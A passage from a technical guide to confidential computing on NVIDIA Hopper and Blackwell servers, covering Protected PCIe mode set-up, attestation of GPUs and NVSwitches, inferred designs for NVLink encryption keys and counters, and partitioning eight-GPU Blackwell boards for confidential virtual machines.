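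The administrator next sets the mode with NVIDIA's `gpu-admin-tools`. A GPU cannot be in CC mode and Protected PCIe mode at once, so the administrator first runs the tool on every NVIDIA device with `--set-cc-mode=off`, and then with `--set-ppcie-mode=on`. Both commands need a reset to take effect. The second must be run on the four switches as well as the eight GPUs. The setting survives reboots and power cuts, so returning the server to normal use also requires a command.

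The tool cannot change modes from a host that runs Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to run at start-up. Nertney suggests either disabling Secure Boot or changing the mode from inside the guest (the virtual machine). In principle, the customer loses little protection if Secure Boot is disabled, because the threat model already treats the host as hostile.

The host then attaches all twelve devices to the CVM by passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of physical hardware. On Linux, the administrator binds each device to VFIO, a stub driver that holds it for the virtual machine. Because of a fault in older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, the host needs twice as much memory as it gives to its guests, according to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025).

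The customer installs the GPU driver and starts the fabric manager inside the CVM, so the host cannot read the memory of the software that configures the switches. The customer also has to enable persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPUs. If the driver exits, it destroys the session keys, and the GPU will not establish new ones until a reset has wiped its memory.

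Two checks confirm the set-up. First, `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q` should show "Multi-GPU Mode: Protected PCIe". It also reports "CC State: OFF" on a correctly configured server, so a monitoring script written for single GPUs may raise a false alarm. Second, `nvidia-smi topo -m` should print NV18 for every pair of GPUs, meaning 18 working NVLink connections, and `nvidia-smi topo -p2p n` should print OK for every pair.

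NVIDIA's Confidential Containers architecture can do some of this work for customers who use containers. The *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 list H100s in Protected PCIe mode as a supported configuration.

### Attesting twelve devices

The connection checks show that the links work. They do not prove that the devices are genuine or run the right firmware, so NVIDIA provides a separate verifier for Protected PCIe, which runs inside the CVM. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a full run, and NVIDIA describes the steps in its architecture guide:

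1. The verifier counts the devices. In the sample run, it finds eight GPUs and four switches.
2. It checks that each GPU and each switch is in the right mode.
3. It generates a nonce, a random number that every report must include so that nobody can reuse an old one. The driver then collects a signed report from each GPU.
4. It verifies the GPU reports, including their signatures and firmware fingerprints, either on the server or through NVIDIA's remote attestation service.
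5. It collects and verifies the reports from the four switches in the same way. The sample run uses a new nonce for them.
6. It tests the results against a policy, a file of rules that says which results are acceptable.
7. It checks the topology, to confirm that the devices connect to each other in the expected arrangement.
8. It marks the GPUs as ready, and they begin to accept work.

Version 1 of the verifier has a fixed policy, and NVIDIA now advises customers to move to version 2. According to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, version 2 can use the customer's own policy file, which could, for instance, reject firmware that NVIDIA still accepts. Version 2 can also check reports that another program collected earlier, against a nonce that the customer supplies.

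This last feature matters for releasing the key to the model's weights. The verifier does not release that key, and a GPU's ready state does not prove that anyone has attested the GPU. An administrator inside the CVM can set the ready state with a single command, and a GPU in the developer variant of CC mode starts with it set, though it then fails attestation. The company that owns the model should therefore use its own machine to decide whether to release the key.

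The company's key server would send a fresh nonce to the CVM, which would return the CPU's report, eight GPU reports and four switch reports. The server would check all thirteen reports and the topology, and only then send the key, encrypted so that only that CVM can read it. The server needs the CPU's report because the other twelve do not identify the software in the virtual machine. Without it, an operator could collect twelve genuine reports from a virtual machine it controls. Cloud providers have begun to build this kind of check into their services. Google Cloud, for example, defines a record type for attesting eight Hopper GPUs with four switches.

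A customer who didn't verify the switches could still get eight valid GPU reports, since each report covers only the GPU that signed it. The customer would not notice a switch whose outdated firmware has a known flaw, or one whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked. They would also miss altered firmware that kept a copy of every packet while forwarding it correctly, because the links would look normal. Each GPU has four or five of its 18 links to each switch, so a single altered switch could copy everything on 22% to 28% of each GPU's links. A missing switch is easier to spot, because each GPU would have only 13 or 14 working links.

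### Limits and signs of failure

Some features that the GPUs have outside confidential computing remain unavailable even when the links are trusted. NCCL is the only communication library that NVIDIA supports in this mode. According to NVIDIA, programs can still copy data between GPUs themselves with the ordinary asynchronous copy function, once they have enabled access between the two GPUs. The functions made specifically for copying between GPUs return errors, and copies that would have to pass through the host's memory fail.

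CUDA IPC, which lets one process use GPU memory that belongs to another, does not work either. Serving programs often run one process per GPU, and those with their own all-reduce code may rely on IPC to share buffers. Those that do would have to use NCCL instead. The reason for the restriction is unclear. NVIDIA's general explanation is that memory handles cannot leave the trusted boundary, but IPC works in ordinary CC mode, and in Protected PCIe mode all the processes run inside the same CVM. In the developer forum thread *Questions about PPCIe Mode Behaviors and CUDA IPC Support*, a user asked NVIDIA to explain this limit and two others.

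Protected PCIe mode also lacks multicast. The driver functions that set it up return errors, so programs must send data to each GPU separately. Collectives that depend on multicast for speed may run slower than on an unprotected server, even though the NVLink connections carry plaintext.

Network cards also cannot use GPUDirect RDMA to read GPU memory directly in either of Hopper's modes, so data for another server has to travel through the CVM and is encrypted on the way. NVIDIA's profiling tools do not work in either mode, which makes performance problems harder to diagnose.

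Most of these restrictions come from the August 2025 release notes. NVIDIA's later operations guide repeats the ones on IPC and multicast, and Nertney's April 2026 guide still presents Protected PCIe as Hopper's only multi-GPU mode. Neither guide repeats the air-cooling and NCCL requirements, so operators with a driver newer than 580 should check those requirements in that driver's release notes.

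NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* for the verifier describes some of the faults below, and the release notes and the two operating guides describe the rest. The verifier uses the NVML software library to query the GPUs and the NSCQ library to query the switches.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU or switch vanishes from the PCIe bus after a power cycle | Fault in HGX firmware 1.6.0 | Reboot, then install 1.8.0 or later |
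| The driver exits and will not load again | The GPU needs a reset before it will agree on new keys | Reset the GPU and keep persistence mode on |
| The driver fails to load after someone has cleared the ready state | The driver requires the ready state after attestation | Reset the whole virtual machine |
| The verifier reports that NVML timed out | Faulty driver installation | Reinstall the GPU driver and fabric manager |
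| The verifier prints an NSCQ warning | The switch driver does not match the GPU driver | Install the matching version |
| NVIDIA's sample program `p2pBandwidthLatencyTest` fails | Normal in this mode | Test the links with NCCL instead |
| Programs run up to 10% slower than expected | Fault in NCCL 2.26.2 | Install 2.26.3 or later |
| Transfers fail and the program crashes after long use | A copy engine has run out of IVs | Restart the CVM |

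### Keys that last as long as the CVM

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software can replace encryption keys automatically. The release notes from the same month list Protected PCIe as an exception, with the keys for PCIe traffic lasting until the customer shuts down the CVM and starts a new one. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with access to the system could record the ciphertext and try to break it or the key.

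The mathematics of AES-GCM suggests that heavy use alone adds little risk. Under one key, AES never produces the same 16-byte output for two different inputs, whereas truly random blocks would eventually repeat. An observer who records σ blocks can use this difference to tell the cipher's output from random data, but with an advantage over guessing of at most about

σ² / 2¹²⁹

Lee and colleagues quote a CPU encryption speed of 4 GB per second from NVIDIA. If one key protected data at that rate for a year, the observer would record about 8 × 10¹⁵ blocks, and the advantage would be roughly one in ten million. Even a successful observer would gain only a slight statistical clue about the data. Theft of the key is more serious, because a thief could decrypt all the PCIe traffic recorded since the CVM started.

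Running out of IVs is the more practical problem. Only PCIe traffic uses them up, because data on NVLink isn't encrypted. A server that constantly moves data between CPU and GPU will therefore reach the limit sooner than one that loads a model and then exchanges short prompts and answers. In ordinary CC mode on Hopper, the software can switch to new keys before the IVs run out, but in Protected PCIe mode the customer has to restart the CVM. The release notes give no figure for how long the IVs last, so scheduling restarts is safer than waiting for a crash. After each restart, the customer has to attest all twelve devices again and reload the model through the bounce buffers. A service that cannot pause needs a second server to take over in the meantime.

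## How Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic

With NVLink encryption (NVLE), a Blackwell GPU encrypts data just before it enters an NVLink connection, and the receiving GPU decrypts it on arrival. Cipher circuits in the path to the links do this work, so programs can use ordinary reads and writes between GPUs, and the data no longer waits in a staging area. NVIDIA has published what NVLE provides but very little about how it works, so outsiders have to infer much of the mechanism from the problems any such design must solve.

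### From copy engines to cipher hardware in the links

Copy-engine encryption on Hopper would turn every exchange between GPUs into a staged block copy. Blackwell encrypts traffic at the links instead, so the data can come from any unit on the GPU. A compute unit can write directly into another GPU's protected memory, as it would on an unprotected server. According to one answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell uses "cryptography hardware to encrypt and decrypt at (near) line speeds".

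A B200 can send 900 GB/s over NVLink while receiving the same amount. Encrypting the outgoing traffic means processing about 56 billion 16-byte AES blocks every second. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their server's CPU reaches at most 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, so encrypting in software would take about 65 such cores for each GPU's outgoing traffic alone.

Dedicated circuits can keep up with NVLink traffic because AES-GCM combines each block with a pad of random-looking bytes that does not depend on the data or on any other block. A chip can therefore compute many pads in parallel and start before the data arrives. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security hardware for checking how AI chips are used, notes that the AES step can add close to zero delay, with the authentication tag following separately. Network cards and solid-state drives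 already contain such circuits, though these usually handle less bandwidth.

Spread over 18 links, 56 billion blocks per second is about 3.1 billion per link. A circuit that finishes one block per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz handles 1.5 billion blocks per second, so each link would need roughly two or three such circuits in each direction. These would be a modest addition to a chip with 208 billion transistors.

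### One write from GPU A to GPU B

Suppose GPU A has computed 64 activations of two bytes each during an all-reduce, and GPU B needs them. If only the GPUs hold keys, the write would go as follows:

1. A program on A writes to an address that A's page tables map to B's memory.
2. A's memory system passes the write to the NVLink hardware instead of to A's own memory. The hardware builds a packet with a header, which includes the destination, and a payload of 128 bytes.
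3. A cipher circuit encrypts the payload with a key that A shares with B, and computes a tag.
4. The packet crosses one of A's 18 links to an NVSwitch. The switch reads the destination, looks it up in the routing table that the fabric manager has set up, and forwards the packet.
5. B's cipher circuit recomputes the tag. If the tag matches, the circuit decrypts the payload. If not, B rejects the packet and reports an error.
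6. The activations reach B's protected memory, and B's compute units can read them.

The switch has to read a packet's destination to route it, so at least that part of the header must stay in plaintext. AES-GCM allows this, and its tag can also cover plaintext fields, which stops an attacker from redirecting a packet or changing the address it writes to. The tag can't cover any field that the switch has to change on the way.

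The memory address can be encrypted in transit because only B uses it. Encrypting it would keep an observer from learning which parts of B's memory A reads and writes. Researchers have proposed encrypting addresses and request types on links between processors, but NVIDIA has not said whether NVLE does this.

Links also resend packets that electrical noise has damaged. The sender must repeat the stored ciphertext exactly, because encrypting new data with the same key and IV would break AES-GCM's security.

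### What NVIDIA has published

NVIDIA says NVLE protects confidentiality and integrity inline, with nearly the same throughput as unencrypted operation. NVIDIA supports it on the HGX B200 and B300 for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's management library can also report whether encryption is on, according to the *NVML API Reference Guide*. These statements describe what a customer can expect, but they are not a specification that an outsider could review.

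| Question | What NVIDIA has published |
|---|---|
| What does NVLE protect? | Confidentiality and integrity of traffic between GPUs |
| How fast is it? | Nearly as fast as unencrypted operation |
| Which cipher does it use? | AES-GCM with 256-bit keys for the GPU's external paths in general |
| What does a packet look like? | Nothing |
| Who creates the keys, and which devices share them? | Nothing specific to NVLink |
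| How do the two ends keep their counters in step? | A general method for GPU traffic, not tied to NVLink |
| Does the switch hold a key? | Nothing |

The entry on the cipher is based on the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which describes AES-GCM engines on all paths into and out of the GPU. "All paths" cannot be literally true, because the description also covers Hopper, whose NVLink traffic is plaintext in Protected PCIe mode. AES-GCM is still the most likely cipher for NVLE, because NVIDIA uses it everywhere else in this system and it suits fast hardware.

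Outside research has not supplied the missing details. Gu and colleagues traced the keys on an H100 in detail, but said only that they expected NVLink encryption to arrive with Blackwell. They found NVIDIA's patents hard to interpret because the language is broad enough to cover many different designs.

### Whether the switch holds a key

The most important missing detail is where the encryption ends. In the steps above, A encrypts and only B can decrypt. If each link were protected separately instead, A and the switch would share one key and the switch and B another, so the switch would decrypt every packet and re-encrypt it before sending it on. Both designs protect the data from a probe on the wires, but only GPU-to-GPU encryption also protects it from altered switch firmware.

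Blackwell's faster route to the CPU uses PCIe's own link encryption, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any PCIe switch on the way should support "flow through", meaning that it forwards encrypted packets without decrypting them. NVIDIA's engineers therefore already rely on end-to-end encryption for the chip's other connection. It would be odd for them to trust the NVSwitch more than a PCIe switch, since an untrusted host configures the NVSwitch.

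This makes a switch without keys the more likely design, but doesn't prove it. A customer whose threat model includes altered switch firmware should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether the switch holds keys.

### Who shares a key with whom

If each pair of GPUs has its own key, N GPUs need

N(N − 1)/2

keys, which is 28 for eight GPUs. Each GPU stores seven. The number grows quickly, to 2,556 in a 72-GPU rack, but each GPU there would still need only 71 keys of 32 bytes, or about 2.3 KB.

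A and B also send to each other at the same time. If both directions used one key and both counts started at zero, their first packets would have the same key and IV. The design must put the direction into the IV or use two keys per pair, which makes 56 keys for eight GPUs.

*Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the most complete academic design, uses a single key for the whole server instead of a separate key for each pair. It assumes, much as NVIDIA does, that the attacker controls the operating system and has physical access, but that the CPU and GPU chips and the GPUs' stacked memory are safe. The CPU and GPUs exchange the key at boot. To encrypt a message, the sender combines its own ID, the receiver's ID and a 64-bit message counter, and feeds the result to AES to produce a pad. Because the IDs are part of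 the input, messages between different GPUs get different pads even though the key is the same.

A single key is simpler to manage than pairwise keys, but an attacker who stole it from one GPU could read the traffic of all eight. Stealing one GPU's pairwise keys would expose only the traffic to and from that GPU. The IDs also have to be unique and protected from the host. If an attacker could give two GPUs the same ID, both would produce the same pads under the same key.

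The GPUs also need a way to get the keys. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM already has an encrypted session with each GPU, so it could generate the keys and send each GPU the ones it needs. Alternatively, the GPUs could run a key exchange with each other, but each would have to verify the other's identity. Otherwise, a hostile host or switch could intercept the exchange and agree on a separate key with each GPU.

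*Method for key sharing between accelerators* (2023), a US patent, combines the two approaches. A host device sets up a secure session with each accelerator and sends it a list of the others it should connect to. Each pair then establishes its own session key. In a confidential server, the CVM would have to act as the host device, because the real host could add a device of its own to the list. The patent describes a workable arrangement but is not evidence that Blackwell uses it.

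### Counters and replay

During training, a replayed packet could put the gradients from an earlier step into the current one. NVIDIA's general defence against replay is to have each end derive the IV from its own count of messages. This also saves bandwidth, because the sender doesn't need to transmit the count.

This works only if messages arrive in the order the sender counted them. A Blackwell GPU reaches each neighbour over 18 links and two switches, and packets that take different routes can overtake each other. If packet 501 arrived before packet 500, B would test it with the IV for packet 500 and reject valid data.

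One solution is to keep a separate count for each link. With seven neighbours, 18 links and two directions, a GPU would need 7 × 18 × 2 = 252 counters, or about 2 KB at 64 bits each. The IV would also have to include the link, so that two links never used the same IV under one key, and packets on the same route would have to stay in order. *Securing platform link with encryption* (Chen, Chhabra and colleagues, 2021), an Intel patent for connections that normally allow reordering, describes a packet format that keeps protected packets in order.

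Na and colleagues instead send the 64-bit counter with every message, so the receiver always knows which pad to use. The receiver returns an acknowledgement containing the counter or the tag, and the sender compares it with a stored copy to detect a replay. This scheme adds traffic in both directions. It also detects replays later than NVIDIA's general method, because the acknowledgement must first reach the sender.

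The counter must be long enough not to run out. As an illustration, assume that a GPU sends at the full 900 GB/s in packets with 128 bytes of data, and uses one counter for all of them. It sends about 7 billion packets per second. A 32-bit counter would then last

2³² / (7.03 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 0.6 seconds,

and a 64-bit counter about 83 years. Splitting the traffic evenly over 18 counters extends the 32-bit case to only 11 seconds. A 64-bit count fits easily in AES-GCM's 96-bit IV and leaves 32 bits for labels such as the sender, the receiver and the link.

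Synchronised counters also let both GPUs prepare pads before a message exists, because a pad does not depend on the data. Encrypting the data then takes a single XOR, which needs one clock cycle in Na and colleagues' design, compared with 40 for the full AES-GCM operation. However, each prepared pad takes up space on the chip, and a burst of messages can use up the supply.

Na and colleagues simulated this on four GPUs. With one prepared pad per partner and direction, programs took 121.1% longer on average than without protection, and with sixteen they took 14.0% longer. But total pad storage grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Sixteen pads per partner and direction need 44 KB across four GPUs and 2.8 MB across 32.

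Sharing pads among partners can improve or worsen performance, depending on the method. With the same total storage as four pads per partner and direction, giving every partner a fixed supply slowed programs by 19.5%. When each sender used a single counter for all partners, the slowdown was 166.3%, because receivers could no longer predict which pad they would need. Na and colleagues' scheme monitors traffic and moves pads to the busiest connections. Combined with a method for sending fewer tags, it improved performance over the fixed supply by 11.6% on four GPUs and 17.1% on eight.

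These percentages can't be assumed to hold for Blackwell, because the simulation modelled an old AMD graphics processor with 50 GB/s links and ran general programs such as matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms, not language models. If Blackwell has enough AES circuits to compute pads as packets arrive, it can accept a delay of perhaps tens of nanoseconds instead of storing many pads in advance.

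### What tags take from the link

Tags use bandwidth that would otherwise carry data. NVIDIA has not published the packet size or tag length for NVLE, so the following shares are illustrative. They exclude headers and assume the receiver keeps its own count.

| Data covered by one tag | 16-byte tag | 8-byte tag |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bytes | 11% of the wire | 6% |
| 256 bytes | 6% | 3% |
| 2,048 bytes (16 packets of 128 bytes) | 0.8% | 0.4% |

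A full AES-GCM tag on every small packet therefore adds a lot of overhead. Shorter tags add less but are easier to guess. A randomly guessed 8-byte tag has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right. An attacker can improve those odds somewhat by exploiting the structure of GCM, but forging one packet would still take years at 7 billion attempts per second. A receiver can prevent that many attempts by shutting down the connection after a few failures.

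In the design by Na and colleagues, each 64-byte block carries an 8-byte counter, an 8-byte tag and a 4-byte sender ID, and the receiver returns an 8-byte acknowledgement. These additions raised total traffic between processors by 36.5% on average. With four prepared pads for each partner and direction, the extra traffic accounted for more than half of the slowdown (11.3 of 19.5 percentage points).

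The proposed remedy is to cover several blocks with one tag. GPUs tend to send data in bursts, and in 69.2% of cases, 16 blocks accumulated within 160 clock cycles. The sender can therefore compute a tag for each block and combine the 16 tags into one before sending, and the receiver returns a single acknowledgement. Every block still carries a counter and sender ID, but the extra data per block falls from 28 bytes to about 13.

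Because the blocks share a tag, the receiver gets the first block long before it can verify it. Na and colleagues let the program decrypt and use the data immediately and verify it slightly later. They argue that this is as secure as verifying first, but that holds only if nothing computed from the unverified data leaves the protected chips before verification finishes. Otherwise an attacker could change a number in transit and see how it affects a result.

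External measurements can narrow down which compromise NVIDIA chose but cannot identify it. Asad and Grunseid found that NVLE adds a roughly constant overhead per byte. Fixed-length tags on fixed-size packets would produce that pattern, but so would a cipher circuit slightly slower than the link.

### How long one key can last

An observer's advantage over guessing is at most about σ²/2¹²⁹ after σ blocks under one key. This bound stays tiny for PCIe traffic on Hopper. NVLink is more than 200 times as fast, and because the bound grows with the square of the number of blocks, it is more than 40,000 times as large after the same time.

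At 900 GB/s, one GPU encrypts 2⁴⁸ blocks in about 83 minutes. The table shows what the bound allows in an illustrative worst case, where a single key encrypts all of that GPU's outgoing traffic at full speed.

| Time on one key | Data encrypted | Observer's advantage, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 83 minutes (2⁴⁸ blocks) | 4.5 petabytes | 1 in 8.6 billion |
| 1 day | 78 petabytes | 1 in 29 million |
| 1 year | 28 exabytes | 1 in 216 |

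Using one key for more than 83 minutes does not break the encryption, but using it for a year is harder to defend, because a 1 in 216 chance is far larger than cryptographers normally accept.

How often the keys should change depends on the chosen security margin. A designer who allows an attacker an advantage of 2⁻³² would replace the key about every two hours. TLS 1.3, the standard that protects web traffic, has a much stricter recommended limit of about 24 million full-size records per AES-GCM key, or about 390 GB. A B200 can send that much in less than half a second. Pairwise keys can last longer because each covers only part of the traffic. If a GPU divides its output evenly among seven neighbours and uses a separate key for each, each key reaches 2⁴⁸ blocks after almost ten hours.

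When two GPUs change keys while a model is running, both must switch at the same packet, although packets encrypted with the old key may still be on the way. A common solution is to keep both keys for a short time and mark each packet with a bit that identifies its key. The count can start again from zero under the new key. Changing keys regularly also limits the damage if someone steals one.

It is unknown whether NVLE does any of this. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe automatic key replacement, but the limit they give is on the number of IVs, not the amount of data. NVIDIA states in its driver 580 release notes that key rotation was not yet supported for a single B200 that uses a bounce buffer. That concerns PCIe keys, but it shows that the general description did not apply to every Blackwell configuration at the time. An operator who plans to keep a busy CVM running for months should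 ask NVIDIA how often the NVLink keys change, or restart the CVM at intervals if restarting creates new keys.

### Why pairwise keys conflict with multicast

Multicast sends the same packet to every receiver, so it does not work with pairwise keys. If GPU A encrypts a packet with the key it shares with GPU B, GPU C receives the same ciphertext but cannot decrypt it or check its tag because it has a different key.

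A could encrypt the data seven times and send seven packets. This is secure, but A's links would then carry seven times the traffic, which multicast is meant to avoid.

A shared group key would let all seven receivers read the same packet. Liu (2021) describes a similar scheme in the patent application *System and Method to Securely Broadcast a Message to Accelerators*. The sender encrypts a message once with a session key made for that broadcast. The system looks up each intended recipient's public key so it can deliver the session key to those accelerators only.

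With a group key, a valid tag proves only that some member of the group created the packet, so a compromised GPU could impersonate any other. This matters little in a server where all eight GPUs belong to one CVM, since the customer has to trust all of them anyway. Counters are harder to handle, because A's private messages to B would advance a count that C can't track. Multicast would therefore need its own count for each sender, and every receiver would have to track all of them. A group key would also need replacing whenever the set of GPUs changed.

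A group key alone would not let the switch add up numbers from several GPUs as the data passes through. This is the switch's other collective function, which NVIDIA calls SHARP, and it speeds up all-reduces. The sum of two AES-GCM ciphertexts does not decrypt to the sum of the data, so the switch would have to hold the keys, decrypt the numbers, add them and encrypt the result. Its hardware and firmware would then be part of the trusted computing base.

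NVIDIA blocks multicast in confidential mode on Blackwell, according to Asad and Grunseid, and software that depends on it falls back to slower methods, with a slowdown that varies by workload. The restriction is only weak evidence that Blackwell's switches hold no keys. It would be expected if each pair of GPUs had its own key and the switch had none, but Protected PCIe mode on Hopper also blocks multicast, even though the links there carry plaintext and the switch could copy packets without any key. NVIDIA may therefore have a separate reason for the restriction.

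## Setting up encrypted NVLink on an eight-GPU Blackwell server

In NVIDIA's set-up procedure, the operator puts every GPU into ordinary CC mode, changes one fabric manager setting and assigns several GPUs to the same CVM. No separate command turns NVLink encryption on. Unlike in Protected PCIe mode, the switches stay with the host, so the CVM receives only the GPUs.

### When the feature arrived

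Software support came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes for driver 580 limited each CVM to one Blackwell GPU and called the limit temporary. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink was missing in a CVM with eight GPUs and learned that a later driver release would support it. The thread ends with confirmation that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA added the required fabric manager setting to its documentation in November 2025, and Nertney extended the deployment guide to Blackwell in January 2026.

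The April 2026 version of that guide lists support for several B200s in one CVM, with AMD or Intel processors, Ubuntu 25.10 on the host and Ubuntu 24.04 in the guest. It does not list the B300, although NVIDIA says elsewhere that NVLE works on both. Ubuntu 25.10 is a short-term release whose nine months of updates ended in July 2026, so anyone building a server now should check NVIDIA's compatibility matrix for a newer approved host.

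### Preparing the host

The procedure starts in the BIOS. On Intel machines (Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids), the administrator enables memory encryption, TDX, the TDX loader and SGX, an older Intel feature that isolates small pieces of software. The "TDX Key Split" setting must be above zero, because it reserves some of the CPU's memory keys for CVMs. On AMD machines (Milan, Genoa or Turin), the administrator enables memory encryption, SEV-SNP and the IOMMU, which controls what devices can read in memory.

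The next step is to install the CPU's security firmware. Emerald Rapids needs version 1.x of Intel's TDX module, Granite Rapids needs version 2.x, and AMD processors need SEV firmware 1.51 or later. On Intel, the administrator also adds `nohibernate kvm_intel.tdx=1` to the kernel's start-up options. After a reboot, the output of `sudo dmesg | grep -i tdx` should end with "module initialized". On AMD, the equivalent command should print "SEV-SNP enabled".

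The host then needs the kernel modules `vfio` and `vfio_pci`, which reserve the GPUs for the CVM, and `ib_umad`, which it uses to manage the switches. As on Hopper, the administrator blocks NVIDIA's GPU driver from loading on the host.

Nertney's guide leaves out the services an Intel server needs to produce a CPU report that outsiders can verify. Targon's *Intel TDX Blackwell GPU Setup*, a GPU provider's walk-through of the same procedure, includes them. The operator registers the server with Intel and installs a service that caches Intel's certificates. A second service turns the CVM's local report into a signed one. This service must run on the same machine as the CVM, because the SGX software that signs the report can only check reports from its own processor. Without these services, the GPUs would still pass attestation, but the customer could not prove which virtual machine they belong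 to.

### Starting the fabric manager

Two programs manage the switches on a Blackwell board. The NVLink subnet manager (NVLSM), which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand network switches, fills in the NVSwitch routing tables. The fabric manager sets up routing on the GPU side and creates partitions. The `nvidia-fabricmanager` system service starts and stops both programs.

They reach the switches through the ConnectX-7 bridge, which appears on the host as four PCIe devices. These look like ordinary network cards, except that the two the fabric manager uses have a label in their product data. Resetting either of those two also resets an NVSwitch. If software automatically assigns network cards to virtual machines, the operator should therefore exclude all four devices.

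Before starting the service, the administrator edits `fabricmanager.cfg` and changes

`PARTITION_RAIL_POLICY=greedy` to `PARTITION_RAIL_POLICY=symmetric`

A rail joins one NVLink port on each GPU in a partition. Under the default "greedy" policy, the software looks for the largest possible set of rails and may join port 6 on one GPU to port 5 on another. The "symmetric" policy joins only ports with the same number. NVIDIA tells operators to use "symmetric" with NVLink encryption but does not explain why. The reason may be that each port has its own keys or counters, which match only those of the same-numbered port on the other GPU. The setting is easy to miss because an unencrypted server works without it, and the fabric manager reads it only at start-up.

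Nertney installs both programs on the host but says they can also go in a maintenance virtual machine or the guest itself. For boards with several tenants, NVIDIA recommends a small "service VM" that owns the four bridge devices. NVIDIA's own service VM has two virtual CPUs and 4 GB of memory. The operator still controls the software in a service VM because the operator runs the VM.

The packages depend on the driver version. Before driver 620, the administrator installs NVLink packages from the same branch as the driver. From 620 on, the fabric manager has its own version numbers, starting at 2.0, and needs a library that comes with the GPU driver. Nertney's older steps never install the GPU driver on the host, so anyone using them with a newer fabric manager also needs to install the driver package there to get the library. The kernel modules must stay blocked.

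### Creating the confidential virtual machine

The administrator now runs `gpu-admin-tools` on every GPU, first with `--set-ppcie-mode=off` and then with `--set-cc-mode=on`, and resets the GPU each time. The switches have no mode to set. The host binds the GPUs to VFIO and starts the CVM with all eight attached, but not the ConnectX-7 devices.

Nertney's sample script for Intel accepts a list of GPUs, but the AMD version attaches only one, so an operator has to add an entry for each of the others. The Intel script also builds a guest image whose default accounts have the password 123456. Nertney recommends changing the password after the first start, but the host can reach the login port before then. A customer who doesn't trust the operator should supply an image with their own credentials.

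Inside the CVM, the customer installs the GPU driver and CUDA and turns on persistence mode. AMD guests also need two kernel modules for elliptic-curve cryptography. In this arrangement, the guest does not run a fabric manager. The GPUs send special packets over NVLink to the fabric manager outside the CVM, which returns the settings they need. According to NVIDIA, this protocol works between different driver versions, so the customer does not have to update in step with the host.

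A reboot command shuts a CVM down instead of restarting it. If a customer installs a driver that needs a reboot, the host therefore has to start the CVM again, and the customer must then repeat attestation.

### Attestation before the first job

As on Hopper, the GPUs accept work only after someone inside the CVM sets their ready state, either through NVIDIA's attestation software or with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. The model's owner should again use a separate machine to decide whether to release the key to the weights.

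That machine now checks nine reports, one from the CPU and eight from the GPUs. The Hopper procedure has thirteen because the CVM also holds the four switches. On Blackwell, the customer gets no evidence about the switches' routing tables or the fabric manager. Yin and Wang consider this gap the main remaining weakness of shared boards.

### Partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs

With its default settings, the fabric manager joins all eight GPUs into one group. To divide the board, the operator sets `FABRIC_MODE=1`, which lets other software activate and deactivate partitions. NVIDIA defines 15 for the B200 and B300:

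| Partition numbers | GPUs in each | Which GPUs | NVLink connections per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1–8 | 18 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 1–4 or 5–8 | 18 |
| 4–7 | 2 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8 | 18 |
| 8–15 | 1 | Any single GPU | 0 |

Each GPU in a two-GPU partition keeps all 18 links, so the tenant gets full bandwidth. Partitions that share a GPU cannot be active together, so placement matters. If two single-GPU tenants occupy GPUs 1 and 5, six GPUs are free but no four-GPU partition is available. Placing them on GPUs 1 and 2 would have left GPUs 5 to 8 free for a four-GPU partition. NVIDIA lets operators define custom partitions in a file, but it does not say whether these work with encryption.

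The operator activates a partition before starting the CVM. The fabric manager identifies GPUs by their position on the board, not by PCIe address, so the operator's software has to keep a table that maps one to the other. An error in that table would assign GPUs from outside the partition to the CVM. When the CVM shuts down, the operator deactivates the partition and resets its GPUs if the shutdown has not already reset them.

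Yin and Wang ran this procedure on an eight-GPU B300 server with Intel processors and guest driver 595. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds, which is short next to loading a large model. They had the hardware for a limited time and tested the partition sizes to different depths:

| GPUs per CVM | What worked | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | CUDA programs, direct access between GPUs in both directions, and two CVMs at once | Collectives |
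| 4 | Start-up with all links healthy, and two CVMs at once, both passing GPU attestation | CUDA programs and collectives |
| 8 | The expected layout of links | CUDA programs, copies between GPUs and collectives |

In the two-GPU CVMs, the driver reported NVLink encryption, and copies between the GPUs ran at 510 GB/s. The two-tenant test mentioned earlier used CVMs of this size, and neither tenant could see the host's ConnectX-7 devices. The researchers ran each test only once, did not compare encrypted links with unencrypted ones, and did not try to break the isolation, for instance by sending packets to a GPU in the other partition.

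The missing eight-GPU test matters most, because putting a whole board in one CVM is the obvious choice for a large model. Outdated information in the host's fabric manager blocked that test, so the cause was a software fault rather than a hardware limit. The forum report and Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks on up to eight B200s are better evidence that the full configuration works.

### Whether all the GPUs must go to one CVM

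NVIDIA's documentation for containers appears to forbid what Yin and Wang did. In its Confidential Containers architecture, Kubernetes, a system that assigns work to servers, runs each group of containers in a CVM. The 1.0.0 release notes require every GPU on the host to be in CC mode. If a CVM gets more than one GPU, it must get all of them. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for operators, repeats the requirement for CC mode and rules out splitting one GPU between tenants.

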